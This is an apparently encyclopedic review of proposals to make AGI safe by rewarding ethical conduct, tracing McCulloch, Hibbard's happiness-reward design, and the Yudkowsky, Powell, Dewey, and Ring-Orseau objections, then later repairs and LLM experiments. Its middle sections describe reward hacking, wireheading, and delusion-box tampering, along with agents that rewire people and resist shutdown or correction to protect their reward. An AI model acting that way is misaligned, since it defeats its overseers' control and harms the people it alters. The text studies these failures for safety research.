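# Reward-Trained Ethics: Reinforcement Learning as a Route to Safe AGI

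## The idea of teaching machines ethics through reward, 1952 to 2008

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds human ability in most domains. One proposal for making an AGI safe is to reward it for good conduct instead of giving it a list of moral rules. The system would try different actions, repeat those that earned reward, and so learn ethical behaviour that nobody had managed to write down.

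*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of safety proposals, named two proponents of teaching machines ethics through reward. In 1952, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described a machine that works out the rules of chess from its opponents' reactions. From 2001, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed using human happiness as the reward for superintelligent machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy judged the approach safe only as long as people can keep control of the rewards. Hibbard had withdrawn his version by then.

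### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and score. The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. In the cycle that Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, sets out, the agent holds an internal state, which is its running summary of the situation. It picks an action, gets an observation back from the environment, updates the state and goes round again. The rule that leads from states to actions is the policy. A reward function attaches a number to each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy so that the numbers add up to more. In symbols, the quantity to maximise is:

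V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

The formula adds up the reward R for each state s and action a as the agent follows the policy π from the starting state to the last step T, then averages that total over all the ways chance could make the run turn out. The best policy is the one with the highest average total. Because the total covers the whole run, an agent can do well by accepting a poor reward now for a better one later. The formula has no term for the designers' intentions, so if they want kindness, R has to reward it.

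*Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges* (Barto, 2019) distinguishes rewards from instructions. In supervised learning, a label tells the system what the correct output was, whereas a reward signal only grades what the system did. Whoever gives the grade need not know the correct answer or even have seen the action, much as a critic could score a film from its effect on other viewers. This is most of the appeal for ethics, because people who cannot define decent conduct can often recognise it, and RL seems to require only that.

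### Rules or learning

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and the philosopher Colin Allen gave the two options their usual names, top-down and bottom-up. *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) describes a top-down approach as one in which a stated ethical theory, such as the golden rule or utilitarianism, governs the whole system. In a bottom-up approach, the designers build an environment in which an agent explores, learns and earns reward for praiseworthy behaviour, or they select agents through a process like evolution. In *Artificial Morality* (2005), Allen, Smit and Wallach aimed only for agents that act as if they were moral agents, and left open whether they would really be moral agents.

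Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from a 1942 story, are the standard example used to argue against governing machines by rules. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm; it must obey orders unless that breaks the first law; and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. Asimov went on to write many stories in which the laws go wrong. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that the laws are too ambiguous to implement, and that precise versions would contradict each other in many situations. Broader ethical theories have problems too. A utilitarian program has to add up the consequences of an action, but those consequences continue indefinitely, so it has to stop counting at some point, and utilitarianism does not specify when.

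Wallach also argued that the designer of a simple machine in a narrow setting may be able to list every situation it will meet and program a response to each. As machines gain autonomy, there are too many situations to list. Learning looked attractive because it doesn't need such a list. But Wallach cautioned that learning and evolution are slow even on fast computers, and that it was unclear what goal anyone should set for a machine that was supposed to evolve a morality. The second problem is the more serious one for reward training, because somebody has to decide what earns the reward.

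### McCulloch's ethical machine

McCulloch had an answer half a century earlier, and it was a strange one: nobody has to decide, because the other players will.

In September 1952 Warren McCulloch read *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots* to a conference on science, philosophy and religion in New York, and the journal *Acta Biotheoretica* printed it in 1956. He began by saying that science cannot address good and evil, but can study how creatures come to value things. He accordingly defined ethics as the behaviour that develops between associates and serves the ends their association creates. On that definition, two chess players form a small society, because neither can play alone and the game needs conduct that both will tolerate.

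McCulloch's imagined machine starts with two built-in drives, one to play and one to win. Each drive is a feedback circuit of the kind studied in cybernetics, then a new science of control. Like a thermostat, it detects the gap between the present state and a target and acts to close it, but its feedback loop runs through the opponent. The machine isn't told the rules of chess, and its early moves are close to random. When it makes an illegal move, the opponent stops playing, which leaves the drive to play unsatisfied. The machine stores which conduct led to which result. Its internal state is disrupted by failure but not by success, an arrangement McCulloch took from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. After enough games the machine has inferred the rules, using the same circuits and memory with which it learns to play well. McCulloch passed on an estimate that it would need to store about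 10¹³ bits, a little over a terabyte.

In the abstract he decided that even this assumed too much. If the opponent also quits when a beginner makes too many losing moves, the beginner will learn what winning is and play for it. The beginner then only has to start with the desire to play.

McCulloch compared this machine with two others. A "moral" machine has the rules of the game programmed into it, like a person who follows a revealed or traditional religion. A "virtuous" machine has its parts connected so that it can make only legal moves. He called the machine that learns from its opponents "ethical", and he considered it free because its makers had neither told it what it ought to do nor made it unable to do anything else. All three might play equally good chess, but the ethical machine can also learn Go, checkers or any other game its society plays. In Wallach's later terms, the moral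 machine is top-down and the ethical machine is bottom-up.

McCulloch acknowledged that this freedom has a drawback, which is that the ethical machine can learn the rules only tentatively. It will conclude early on that a player may not move two pieces at once, and then an opponent will castle, moving king and rook together, and cause what McCulloch called consternation. A single game can overturn a rule inferred from any number of earlier games, so the machine has to act on probabilities. This is a nuisance in chess, but it would matter much more if the rules concerned the treatment of people, because a lack of objections so far is weak evidence that an action is allowed.

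He also admitted that if an opponent cheats in some consistent way, the machine will learn the cheating as part of the rules. It learns chess only from what its opponents do and tolerate, so it will never learn a rule that nobody enforces.

The model also covers a society of only two players. John von Neumann's theory of games had shown that with three players, any two can combine against the third, and McCulloch warned his readers not to take the lecture for an analysis of larger groups. Two players can satisfy each other completely while harming someone outside the game, and much of ethics concerns how to treat that person.

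This resembles reward training in the modern sense in several ways. The opponent's walking out meets Barto's test for an evaluative signal, because it marks the move as bad without revealing a good one. There is also trial and error, and a memory that links conduct to results. Similar ideas were circulating at the time. Barto traces reward training to a 1948 report in which Alan Turing sketched a machine in which a pain stimulus cancels tentative entries and a pleasure stimulus makes them permanent. The first simulation of RL in a neural network on a digital computer came in 1954.

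McCulloch's machine has no number to maximise, and the same lecture gives a reason to be suspicious of one. He reported that hungry, sexually deprived male rats consistently choose food over sex, sex over avoiding a shock, and avoiding a shock over food. Six nerve cells are enough to produce such a circular preference, which cannot be put on a scale. Such values, he wrote, "have no common measure". A modern reward signal is a common measure by construction. If it scores food above sex and sex above avoiding a shock, it must also score food above avoiding a shock, although the rats chose the opposite.

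McCulloch's story also differs from the proposal in that nobody is training anybody. The opponents walk out because they want a decent game. He described learning by trial and error and norms enforced by the learner's peers, but no designer choosing a reward to stand for the good, so he is better read as a precursor to the proposal than as the first to make it.

### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column in the magazine *Computer Graphics*, expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years and much more intelligent ones shortly afterwards. He measured their intelligence by how many people they could know well. Humans can know about 200 people well, he wrote, while a machine running on the internet's servers might know billions and could then follow the workings of a whole society in a single thought. A year later he warned that such a machine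 could manipulate society in ways that people would never understand.

Hibbard's remedy was to give the machines emotions, by which he meant the values that reinforce learning, as food and pain do in animals. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into much more capable machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforces whatever the machine has been doing and unhappiness discourages it. Investors already used learning programs to predict security prices, and Hibbard proposed that a machine could likewise learn to predict human happiness, health and wealth, with its designers using the predictions as rewards. In RL terms, the recogniser and the forecasts together make up the reward function, and the policy is whatever behaviour the machine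 finds that keeps their output high.

Hibbard opposed relying on laws to make intelligent machines ethical. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes", and he developed the argument in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* (2002). He argued that any system of laws contains ambiguities and conflicts that only an intelligent judge can resolve. Letting the machines judge their own cases would leave no safeguard, while the complexity of the cases would overwhelm human judges. He compared legal constraints to expert systems, programs that try to capture a specialist's skill in a fixed set of hand-written rules. Expert systems had failed to produce general intelligence because the world is too complicated for any such set. He argued that judgement is itself an intelligent behaviour, and that intelligent behaviours come from reinforcement.

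This is a good argument against fixed rules, but it less clearly supports using happiness instead, which is ambiguous too. Hibbard argued that democracy already trusts people to be the best judges of their own interests, so a machine that responds to their happiness defers to the right authority. But people's interests conflict. He expected the machines to learn to balance them from human teachers, who he asked be sane and of good will, so his proposal still relies on the kind of judge he had rejected.

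Hibbard's scheme is also more top-down than its usual classification suggests. The machine learns its behaviour, but Hibbard had already decided that the happiness of all humans is what counts, a moral theory closely related to utilitarianism. He knew that the deaths of unhappy people could raise average happiness, so he did not want the machine to maximise a single number of that kind. His model was a mother's love for her children, in which she values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. This makes clear what he wanted, but an RL agent needs a number at every step, and in 2001 and 2002 he had not said how to derive one from a mother's love.

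Hibbard wanted the machines to have no values in their own interest. He noted that love usually includes wanting company, and that a superintelligence that wanted company could be a menace to anyone who preferred to be alone. He suggested rewarding the machine when people want to be with it, so that it would try to be good company without forcing itself on them. In 2002 he allowed one exception, for interests that derive from serving people. For instance, a machine would come to value the accuracy of its predictions because accurate predictions help it serve people. He thought such interests were safe because they stay subordinate to human ones.

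### Revisions, 2004 to 2008

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, with many other actions in between. Working out which action deserves the credit is called the credit assignment problem. It is acute for happiness, because what makes someone happy for an afternoon can make their life worse. In 2002, Hibbard proposed using a simulator, which can run through years of events in moments, so that a learning mechanism can connect events that are far apart in time. *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004) made the simulator part of the machine's design. Some of the machine's learning processes are rewarded only for accurate predictions, and together they build a model that traces causes to effects. Others control the machine's actions and are rewarded only for human happiness.

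Hibbard now also wanted rewards in the distant future to count heavily. RL programs commonly multiply each later reward by a discount factor, once per step. With a factor of 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of its full value; with 0.999, it counts for about 95 percent. A machine using 0.9 would sacrifice a person's next decade for a pleasant evening, while one using 0.999 has a reason to study what makes people happy over the long run.

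The 2004 paper also began to express the example of the mother in arithmetic. It proposed giving unhappiness more weight than happiness, so that effort goes to those who are worst off, and keeping the dead in the sum at the lowest possible value. Suppose that, on a scale from −10 to 10, nine people are at 8 and one is at −8. The average is 6.4. If the unhappy person dies and is no longer counted, the average rises to 8, and the machine is rewarded for the death. If the dead person is counted at −10, the average falls to 6.2. This gives the machine a reason to prevent the death of anyone above the bottom of the scale, but not of someone already at the bottom with no prospect of improvement, because the sum is the same whether that person lives or dies.

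The largest change was to the recogniser, which Hibbard had wanted hard-wired in 2001. By 2004 he thought this unsafe in a world that machine intelligence would be changing. He proposed that the machine keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the humans it currently recognised. In an email to several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) rejected the hard-wired version outright. He argued that people might one day be happier in other physical forms, and that a superintelligence with a fixed recogniser might see this and rebuild itself to keep counting them as human. In that case, designers would do better to build in continued learning from the start. He kept long-term human happiness as the basic reward.

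Continued learning answers the problem of a changing humanity, but it also introduces a circularity. The machine's current idea of who is human determines whose agreement counts, and that agreement shapes its next idea of who is human. Hibbard rightly pointed out that people learn to read one another in much the same way throughout their lives, but no one person's reading decides whose agreement counts.

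The last version came in Hibbard (2008), *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*. The reward was now people's expression of "long-term life satisfaction rather than short-term euphoria", and general human consensus set the standard for recognising minds and their emotions. Hibbard also expected people to enhance their own brains, so he proposed that any mind, human or machine, that wants much more than normal human intelligence must value the life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. He no longer objected to combining the happiness of many minds into one reinforcement value, and he treated the method as one of the details, which he conceded would be tricky.

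One of them removed the exception he had made in 2002. He now saw that a mind rewarded for accurate prediction might take resources away from people to predict better. He therefore added the condition that the mind should increase its computing resources only when its own simulation models show a net gain in the happiness of others.

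## The objections that led Hibbard to withdraw the proposal, 2006 to 2015

### The smiley-face argument

In June 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, sent several mailing lists a draft book chapter on the risks of AI. He used Hibbard's 2001 column as an example of technical failure, in which a program runs exactly as written but does not do what its programmers think it does. Yudkowsky imagined engineers training a network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, then hard-wiring the result into a superintelligence as its values. He asked whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces", a question Hibbard (2006) quoted in *Reply to AIRisk*. If the network scores a smiley as a smile, making smileys is a very easy way to get reward, and a machine with good enough manufacturing would make as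 many as it could.

Yudkowsky supported this with a story about the US Army, which he later retold in the essay *Magical Categories* (2008), admitting that it might not be true. In the story, researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It sorted another 100 photographs correctly, but in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

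Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using a network like the army's. He wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than any human and would not mistake smileys for people. In his public reply he called the scenario contradictory, because it needs a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a person. He also asked Yudkowsky to say whether RL must fail at intelligence or at friendliness. If the claim was about friendliness, he wanted Yudkowsky to test it against Hibbard's newer design, in which the machine keeps relearning what human happiness looks like.

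Yudkowsky told Hibbard that this reply depends on a machine that can read its own code and reject it if the results look foolish. But the machine is the code, and it contains nothing else that could object. Training wouldn't catch the problem in time either, because a weak machine can't make molecular smileys, so nobody ever marks one as a wrong answer. By the time the machine can make them, its trainers' disapproval counts for little against the reward.

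A week later Yudkowsky offered Hibbard a more careful version, which became the core of *Magical Categories*. Any machine can detect that a smiley and a human smile are different images. Classifying them as people would is much harder, because the images carry no label. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2 to the power of that number ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. A huge number of these sortings fit any set of training examples perfectly but classify the remaining pictures differently. The machine adopts one of them according to how it generalises, and more computing power does not make it generalise the way its designers would.

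Hibbard's best answer, on 15 June, was that people agree on categories well enough to understand one another, even though they disagree about borderline cases. Nobody thinks a molecular smiley face is a human being, for example. Hibbard argued that a machine rewarded for classifying as people do would learn that consensus.

### Recognising happiness and pursuing it

The two men were partly answering different questions. Hibbard was defending the claim that a machine can learn to recognise happiness, while Yudkowsky was asking whether the training would make the machine pursue happiness as people understand it.

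Hibbard was right that a superintelligence would be good at recognising smiles, since what people call a smile is a fact it could learn. But in his 2001 design, the reward comes from a recogniser that engineers trained earlier and then fixed in place. The machine could know that no human would accept a smiley as a smile and still earn reward for making one. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) makes the same point using Hume's law, the principle that facts alone never settle what ought to be done. An accurate model of the world and skill at planning do not determine a machine's goals.

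The smiley-face example was a poor one for Yudkowsky's purpose, because it looks like a mistake about what a smile is. *Magical Categories* has a better example, in which the machine's concept of a smile matches Hibbard's in every case. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it is strong enough, it fixes human faces into permanent smiles and mass-produces them, without misclassifying anything. Rewarding agreement, as Hibbard proposed from 2004, leads to the same problem, because the machine can manufacture things that agree with it.

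Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thought Hibbard had won the exchange. His paper *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* proposed a check that makes the machine consult its programmers whenever its plans seem to depart from their intentions. Yudkowsky had considered such a check and called it an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why it would do that before asking whether it was allowed to. He thought Yudkowsky had assumed, without saying so, that efficiency takes priority over everything else. In his view, designers could give it a lower priority.

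Designers could require the machine to ask first, but they would then be relying on a rule about the order of actions, and the appeal of reward training was that it would need no such rules. If approval only adds to a total that the machine maximises, asking first is worthwhile only when it leads to a higher total.

### Pleasure centres

Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, raised a simpler objection. He wrote to Hibbard that even the improved design "immediately and obviously" fails, because a machine that has located people's pleasure centres can just leave them switched on.

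Hibbard replied that the machine should go by expressions of long-term life satisfaction, not immediate pleasure. Powell answered that it could then switch on the "satisfaction centers, or whatever". Powell said he would leave people's brains alone because he cared about what they said they wanted, while Hibbard's machine would pursue only their happiness.

Hibbard answered that people recognise long-term life satisfaction in those who are active, have love in their lives, do meaningful work and enjoy intelligent conversation, not in someone whose pleasure centres are permanently on. He said the machine would share this understanding. He also thought Powell's contrast was false, since people express their emotions largely through what they say.

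Hibbard's reply answers the crudest version of the objection, in which everyone lies in bed in a stupor, but not the version in which a machine alters people so that they stay active, loving and talkative and are also very easy to satisfy. Their protests beforehand would count as unhappiness, but only while they lasted. Because Hibbard had asked for rewards in the distant future to count heavily, fifty contented years would far outweigh one bad week.

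### Reward hacking, reward tampering and wireheading

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend while leaving the reward mechanism intact. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), give the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon discovers that it can do both by driving in circles. Reward tampering means changing the process that computes or delivers the reward, for instance by reprogramming the hardware that dispenses it. Wireheading is the extreme case, where the agent takes over its own reward signal and sets it to the maximum. The word goes back to an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which a rat pressed a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain.

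Authors don't use "wireheading" consistently. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm use "wirehead" for an agent's hijacking of its own reward function. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, extends the term to agents that have no reward signal but falsify their own observations. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a separate term, "direct wireheading", for an agent that deludes itself to satisfy a goal it already has, as opposed to one that is still learning its goal and shifts the evidence towards a goal that is easier to satisfy.

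Under the definitions used here, the smileys example is reward hacking, because the recogniser works as its engineers built it to. Powell's case is harder to classify, because the machine wireheads the people and leaves its own circuits alone, but the people's reactions are part of the process that produces its reward.

### Dewey's argument

The 2006 dispute was about one design for a reward. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argued that the trouble lies in maximising reward at all, whatever the reward is for. An RL agent's only goal, he noted, is to maximise expected reward, so human goals matter to it only as means. It cures diseases if that is the best available way to get reward, and stops if it finds a better one.

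Designers therefore have to arrange the world so that the agent receives reward only when people get what they want. This may work with a weak agent, but a more intelligent one finds more ways to get reward without giving people what they want. Increasing the agent's intelligence makes it more useful but also harder to control.

Dewey's alternative was an agent that starts out uncertain about what it should value and treats its experience as evidence on the question.

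### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau presented a mathematical version of the problem at the same conference. They modelled their agent on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an ideal agent, which no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Ring and Orseau placed a device called a delusion box between the world and their agent's sensors. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to output anything, including a constant reward of 1, the maximum.

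The agent isn't told that the box exists. Let p be the probability it has come to assign to the box, and let r be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it ignores it. The agent compares two options:

- Using the box is worth at least p. If the box exists it pays 1, and if it doesn't, the attempt might earn nothing.
- Leaving the box alone is worth at most p·r + (1 − p)·1, which equals 1 − p(1 − r). This generously assumes that in a world without a box, ordinary work earns the maximum.

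The agent must prefer the box once p is greater than 1 − p(1 − r). Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(2 − r) > 1, or

p > 1/(2 − r)

If ordinary work earns 0.5 on average, the agent uses the box by the time p passes 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If ordinary work earns 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The agent may switch sooner, because the assumption is generous. If ordinary work earns r whether or not there is a box, the agent switches by the time p exceeds r, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Higher rewards for ordinary work therefore delay the switch, but an agent that keeps learning about its own sensors will eventually be nearly certain that the box is there.

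Ring and Orseau argued that agents without rewards are vulnerable too. An agent with a goal defined by its observations programs the box to show that the goal has been achieved, and an agent that tries to predict its observations uses the box to make them predictable. Both lose information about the world as a result, whereas the RL agent can overwrite only its reward and let all other information through. Ring and Orseau compared the RL agent's use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and to learn about the world.

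Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's program. In their simplest case, the program can only stay as it is or become a "simpleton" that repeats one action and receives zero reward for ever. An agent that has set the box to give a reward of 1 gets full reward at every step while its program is intact, and none once it changes. Maximising reward then means keeping its program unchanged, so the best RL agent behaves exactly like an agent built only to survive. It can also foresee threats to its program, including anyone planning to switch it off or correct it.

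Ring and Orseau presented these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and gave proofs only where they could. They assumed unlimited computing power and an agent that has already explored enough to suspect the box. They proposed the equivalence with a survival agent for the special case in which the agent knows its environment fully, and expected a learning agent to eventually behave in much the same way. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that an ordinary RL agent may never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. This makes the RL agents of 2012 less worrying, but it doesn't defend the proposal, which needed reward training to work in a superintelligence.

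Of the agents that Ring and Orseau compared, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box, because it can't learn anything from a box that it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau suggested that this kind of agent may be the best basis for an AGI. But an agent that values only information has no reason to treat people well.

### Hibbard's retraction and repair

Hibbard withdrew his proposal in September 2012. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard 2012), he wrote that the AI would maximise its reinforcement by modifying people so that it could more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He credited the general point to Hutter's 2005 book and to Dewey, and applied it to all three versions of his idea, from 2001, 2004 and 2008. He still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, but now considered it "moot".

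The retraction doesn't mention Powell, who had made much the same objection six years earlier. In the meantime, Hibbard had stopped treating the problem as a failure of recognition. The modified people really would be satisfied, and a perfect recogniser would correctly report that they were.

Hibbard had been working on a replacement. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he dealt with the delusion box by changing what the agent scores. A utility function assigns scores to outcomes, and the agent acts to maximize the score. Ring and Orseau's agents score their observations, which the box can fake. Hibbard's agent builds a model of the world from its observations and actions, and scores the state of the world according to that model. The model includes the agent's reprogramming of the box, so it predicts that doing this will improve the observations without improving the world. It also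 predicts that the agent will then know less about the world and choose worse actions.

Hibbard compared this with his reasons for not taking methamphetamine. He predicted from his model of the world that the drug would stop him valuing his health and his wife, both of which he valued now. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* supports part of this with a theorem that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the underlying state of the world, and not on its deluded perceptions. Hibbard told its authors that his functions were different in spirit from the ones in the theorem.

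An agent with an accurate view of the world can still alter the people in it, so Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) divided the work between two agents. The first only watches people as many separate, human-level programs talk to them, and produces a model of the world that includes a model of each person's values. The second agent acts, and it scores a possible future by having each modelled person rate that future from 0 to 1 and combining the ratings, with more weight given to improving the lowest.

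The outcome depends on which version of the person gives the rating. Suppose that someone today would rate a life of engineered contentment at 0.1 and an ordinary good life at 0.8, but would rate the engineered life at 1 after being altered to enjoy it. If the altered person's rating counts, the agent does best by making the alteration, which repeats the error of 2001. Hibbard chose the present person's rating, which gives the alteration 0.1, so the agent has no reason to make it. He also fixed the list of people at the moment the second agent starts work, so that the agent can't raise its score by creating people who are easy to please.

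Hibbard admitted that he couldn't prove his later design safe. The modelled person only looks around a simulated future and doesn't live through it, and human values do not meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function. The design is also no longer reward training, because the acting agent receives no reward signal and people's reactions serve as evidence about what they value.

A drawback of the design is that people's values in the year it is switched on would govern the world permanently. Hibbard therefore suggested that the agent periodically relearn people's values and redefine its utility function to match. He acknowledged that this carried risks. Proofs that an agent will not choose to change its own utility function don't apply when the designers have scheduled the change.

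Whether relearning restores the old incentive depends on which values the agent uses to plan, which Hibbard left unspecified. If it plans to score well by whatever values it will hold after the next update, the incentive returns in full, because the agent can alter people today, relearn their values tomorrow and collect high ratings from then on. If it plans only by its current values, it gains nothing by making people easier to please, but it has a different reason to interfere. A future version with different values would do less to satisfy its current ones, so the agent benefits from keeping people's values as they are or from controlling what it will learn about them.

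In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) named the general problem, worked out when it arises for certain kinds of agent, and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Hibbard's suggestion that the current members of the list decide by consensus who joins it also reintroduces the circularity of his 2004 design.

### The survey's verdict

Sotala and Yampolskiy cited the retraction in their survey and gave two grounds for rejecting reward training as a route to safe AGI. The first applies to bottom-up methods in general. Rewarding an AGI for the right behaviour may make it behave well in tests but doesn't guarantee that it will do so in other situations, because the processes behind its behaviour may be very different from those in a person who acts the same way. They borrowed an example from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. An AGI might hold the reasonable-sounding principle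 that it is no crime to painlessly kill someone to gain some other good if that person will die within a microsecond anyway. No human has ever been able to redefine a microsecond as a thousand years, so no test based on human experience would reveal that the AGI considers such a redefinition allowed.

The second objection is specific to reward and comes from Dewey, who argued that reward training works only while the AGI cannot change its environment against its controllers' will. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that neither RL nor the two evolutionary approaches they considered "seems workable".

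The second ground is stronger than the first. How far good behaviour carries over from tests to new situations is partly an empirical question, and in 2015 there was no AGI to test. The lack of guarantees is also a weak objection when no rival method offers any. The second ground applies even if training succeeds, because an agent that has learned precisely to maximise its reward has the most to gain from overpowering whoever controls it. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought value learning was more promising in the long term, and they listed Hibbard's 2012 design under that approach, alongside Dewey's.

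## Attempts to repair the proposal, 2013 to 2025

### Raising an AGI in stages

Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, accepted most of the case against reward. They agreed that an agent maximising reward might seize the channel that delivers it, or force people to send high scores. They therefore proposed using reward only at the start, to teach the agent which states of the world are good. The agent stores those judgements and from then on pursues the states themselves. As its model of the world becomes more abstract, it can value more abstract things, and its teachers guide it by appealing to values it already has. Potapov and Rodionov noted that parents teach children in this way.

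Hibbard's 2012 design had a first stage in which the system only watched people and learned. Potapov and Rodionov thought a separate learning stage was impossible, because new people with unknown values keep arriving. They also thought it was unnecessary, because an infant AGI can't make a dangerous plan if it lacks the concepts the plan would need. In their view, its values and abilities could grow together.

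The experimenters tested the idea on a very small scale. An agent moved through ten levels of five states each and collected random rewards between 0 and 1, but one action on the last level also carried a "social" penalty of 100. After training, the experimenters removed the penalty and reshuffled the ordinary rewards. In the simplest of three environments, an ordinary RL agent ended up in the bad state 30.2 percent of the time. An agent that had stored its earlier values and counted them as part of its reward ended up there 2.1 percent of the time, the same rate as an agent that still received the penalty. In the other two environments, stored values cut the rate from 78.4 to 8.9 percent and from 60 to 2.1 percent.

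So an agent can keep a lesson after the teacher has left. But this agent could not alter its reward, and the bad state never moved. A real AGI's teachers would have to finish instilling each value before the AGI could manipulate them. They would also have to get each value right, because the AGI would build later values on it. Potapov and Rodionov conceded that nobody can prove the approach safe.

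### Rewarding what people usually do

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, addressed a more practical problem. The designer of a shopping robot can write a reward for fetching groceries, but can't list every ethical situation the robot will meet, such as finding a lost child or a wet floor. Wu and Lin assumed that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are doing. Records of ordinary behaviour should then contain the ethical information missing from the reward, even if the people recorded were not shopping.

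Their method adds a second term to the task reward, which compares the agent's policy with a policy estimated from the human records:

- If the agent favours an action more than people do, and people almost never take it, the agent gets a penalty.
- If people nearly always take an action and the agent is less inclined to, the agent gets a bonus for taking it.
- Otherwise the term is zero.

The penalty or bonus grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

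In the Grab a Milk experiment, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten grid to reach a carton of milk in the opposite corner. It earns 20 for reaching the milk and loses 1 for any other move. The room also contains sixteen babies, five of them crying. Entering a crying baby's square comforts the baby, and entering a quiet baby's square hurts it, but neither affects the task reward. All 48,620 of the shortest routes, each 18 steps long, therefore earn the same task reward. With the extra term added to the reward, the robot hurt fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, and it learned to reach the milk about as quickly as without it. It also comforted more babies than the "people" it learned from, who reacted only to babies next to them, while the robot could plan a route.

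However, Wu and Lin simulated those people, generating the records with random walkers that spared quiet babies and comforted adjacent crying ones with a probability of 95 percent. The experiment therefore shows that the method can transfer a rule to a reward-trained agent when the recorded behaviour contains that rule. Real behaviour also includes the things people commonly do wrong, from which McCulloch's machine would have learned to cheat.

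The formula creates a further difficulty for an AGI. When no person has ever faced a situation, the records give no basis for favouring one action over another, so the estimated human policy gives every action the same probability. That probability is neither very low nor very high, so the extra term vanishes. The term therefore gives the least guidance in the situations where a superintelligence would differ most from people.

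### Moral rewards for a language model

Researchers have since tried moral rewards on large language models (LLMs), which are networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model, to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 points and the other player gets none.

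Tennant and colleagues wrote two moral theories directly into the reward. The "deontological" reward, named after theories that judge an action by whether it obeys a norm, was −3 for defecting against an opponent who had just cooperated and 0 for any other legal move. The "utilitarian" reward was the sum of both players' points. After 1,000 rounds of training against an opponent that copied the model's last move, the deontological model almost always avoided the penalized move, and the utilitarian model had learned to cooperate. A model trained on its own points learned to defect.

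The experimenters then gave the models four other games, with new names for the two actions. The deontological model mostly kept to its norm. The utilitarian model went on cooperating in nearly every case, including in a game where mutual defection earns each player 4 points and mutual cooperation only 1. Its reward was based on the players' total score, so it should have defected in that game, for a total of 8 instead of 2. It had learned to cooperate, which was equivalent to maximising the total in the first game.

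In a less favourable check, the experimenters kept the original action names but swapped their meanings. The selfish model then looked highly moral and the moral models looked less moral, because each kept choosing the name it had learned to choose. *MoralReason* (2025) also criticises the transfer result, arguing that the training was long and the test games were very similar to the training game. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested models without this training and reports that none stayed consistently moral in repeated games once morality and self-interest conflicted.

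Writing the theory into the reward lets people inspect it, which Tennant and colleagues consider an advantage over learning values from people's ratings. It also removes the original appeal of reward training, which was that nobody would have to define good conduct.

### Reward as evidence

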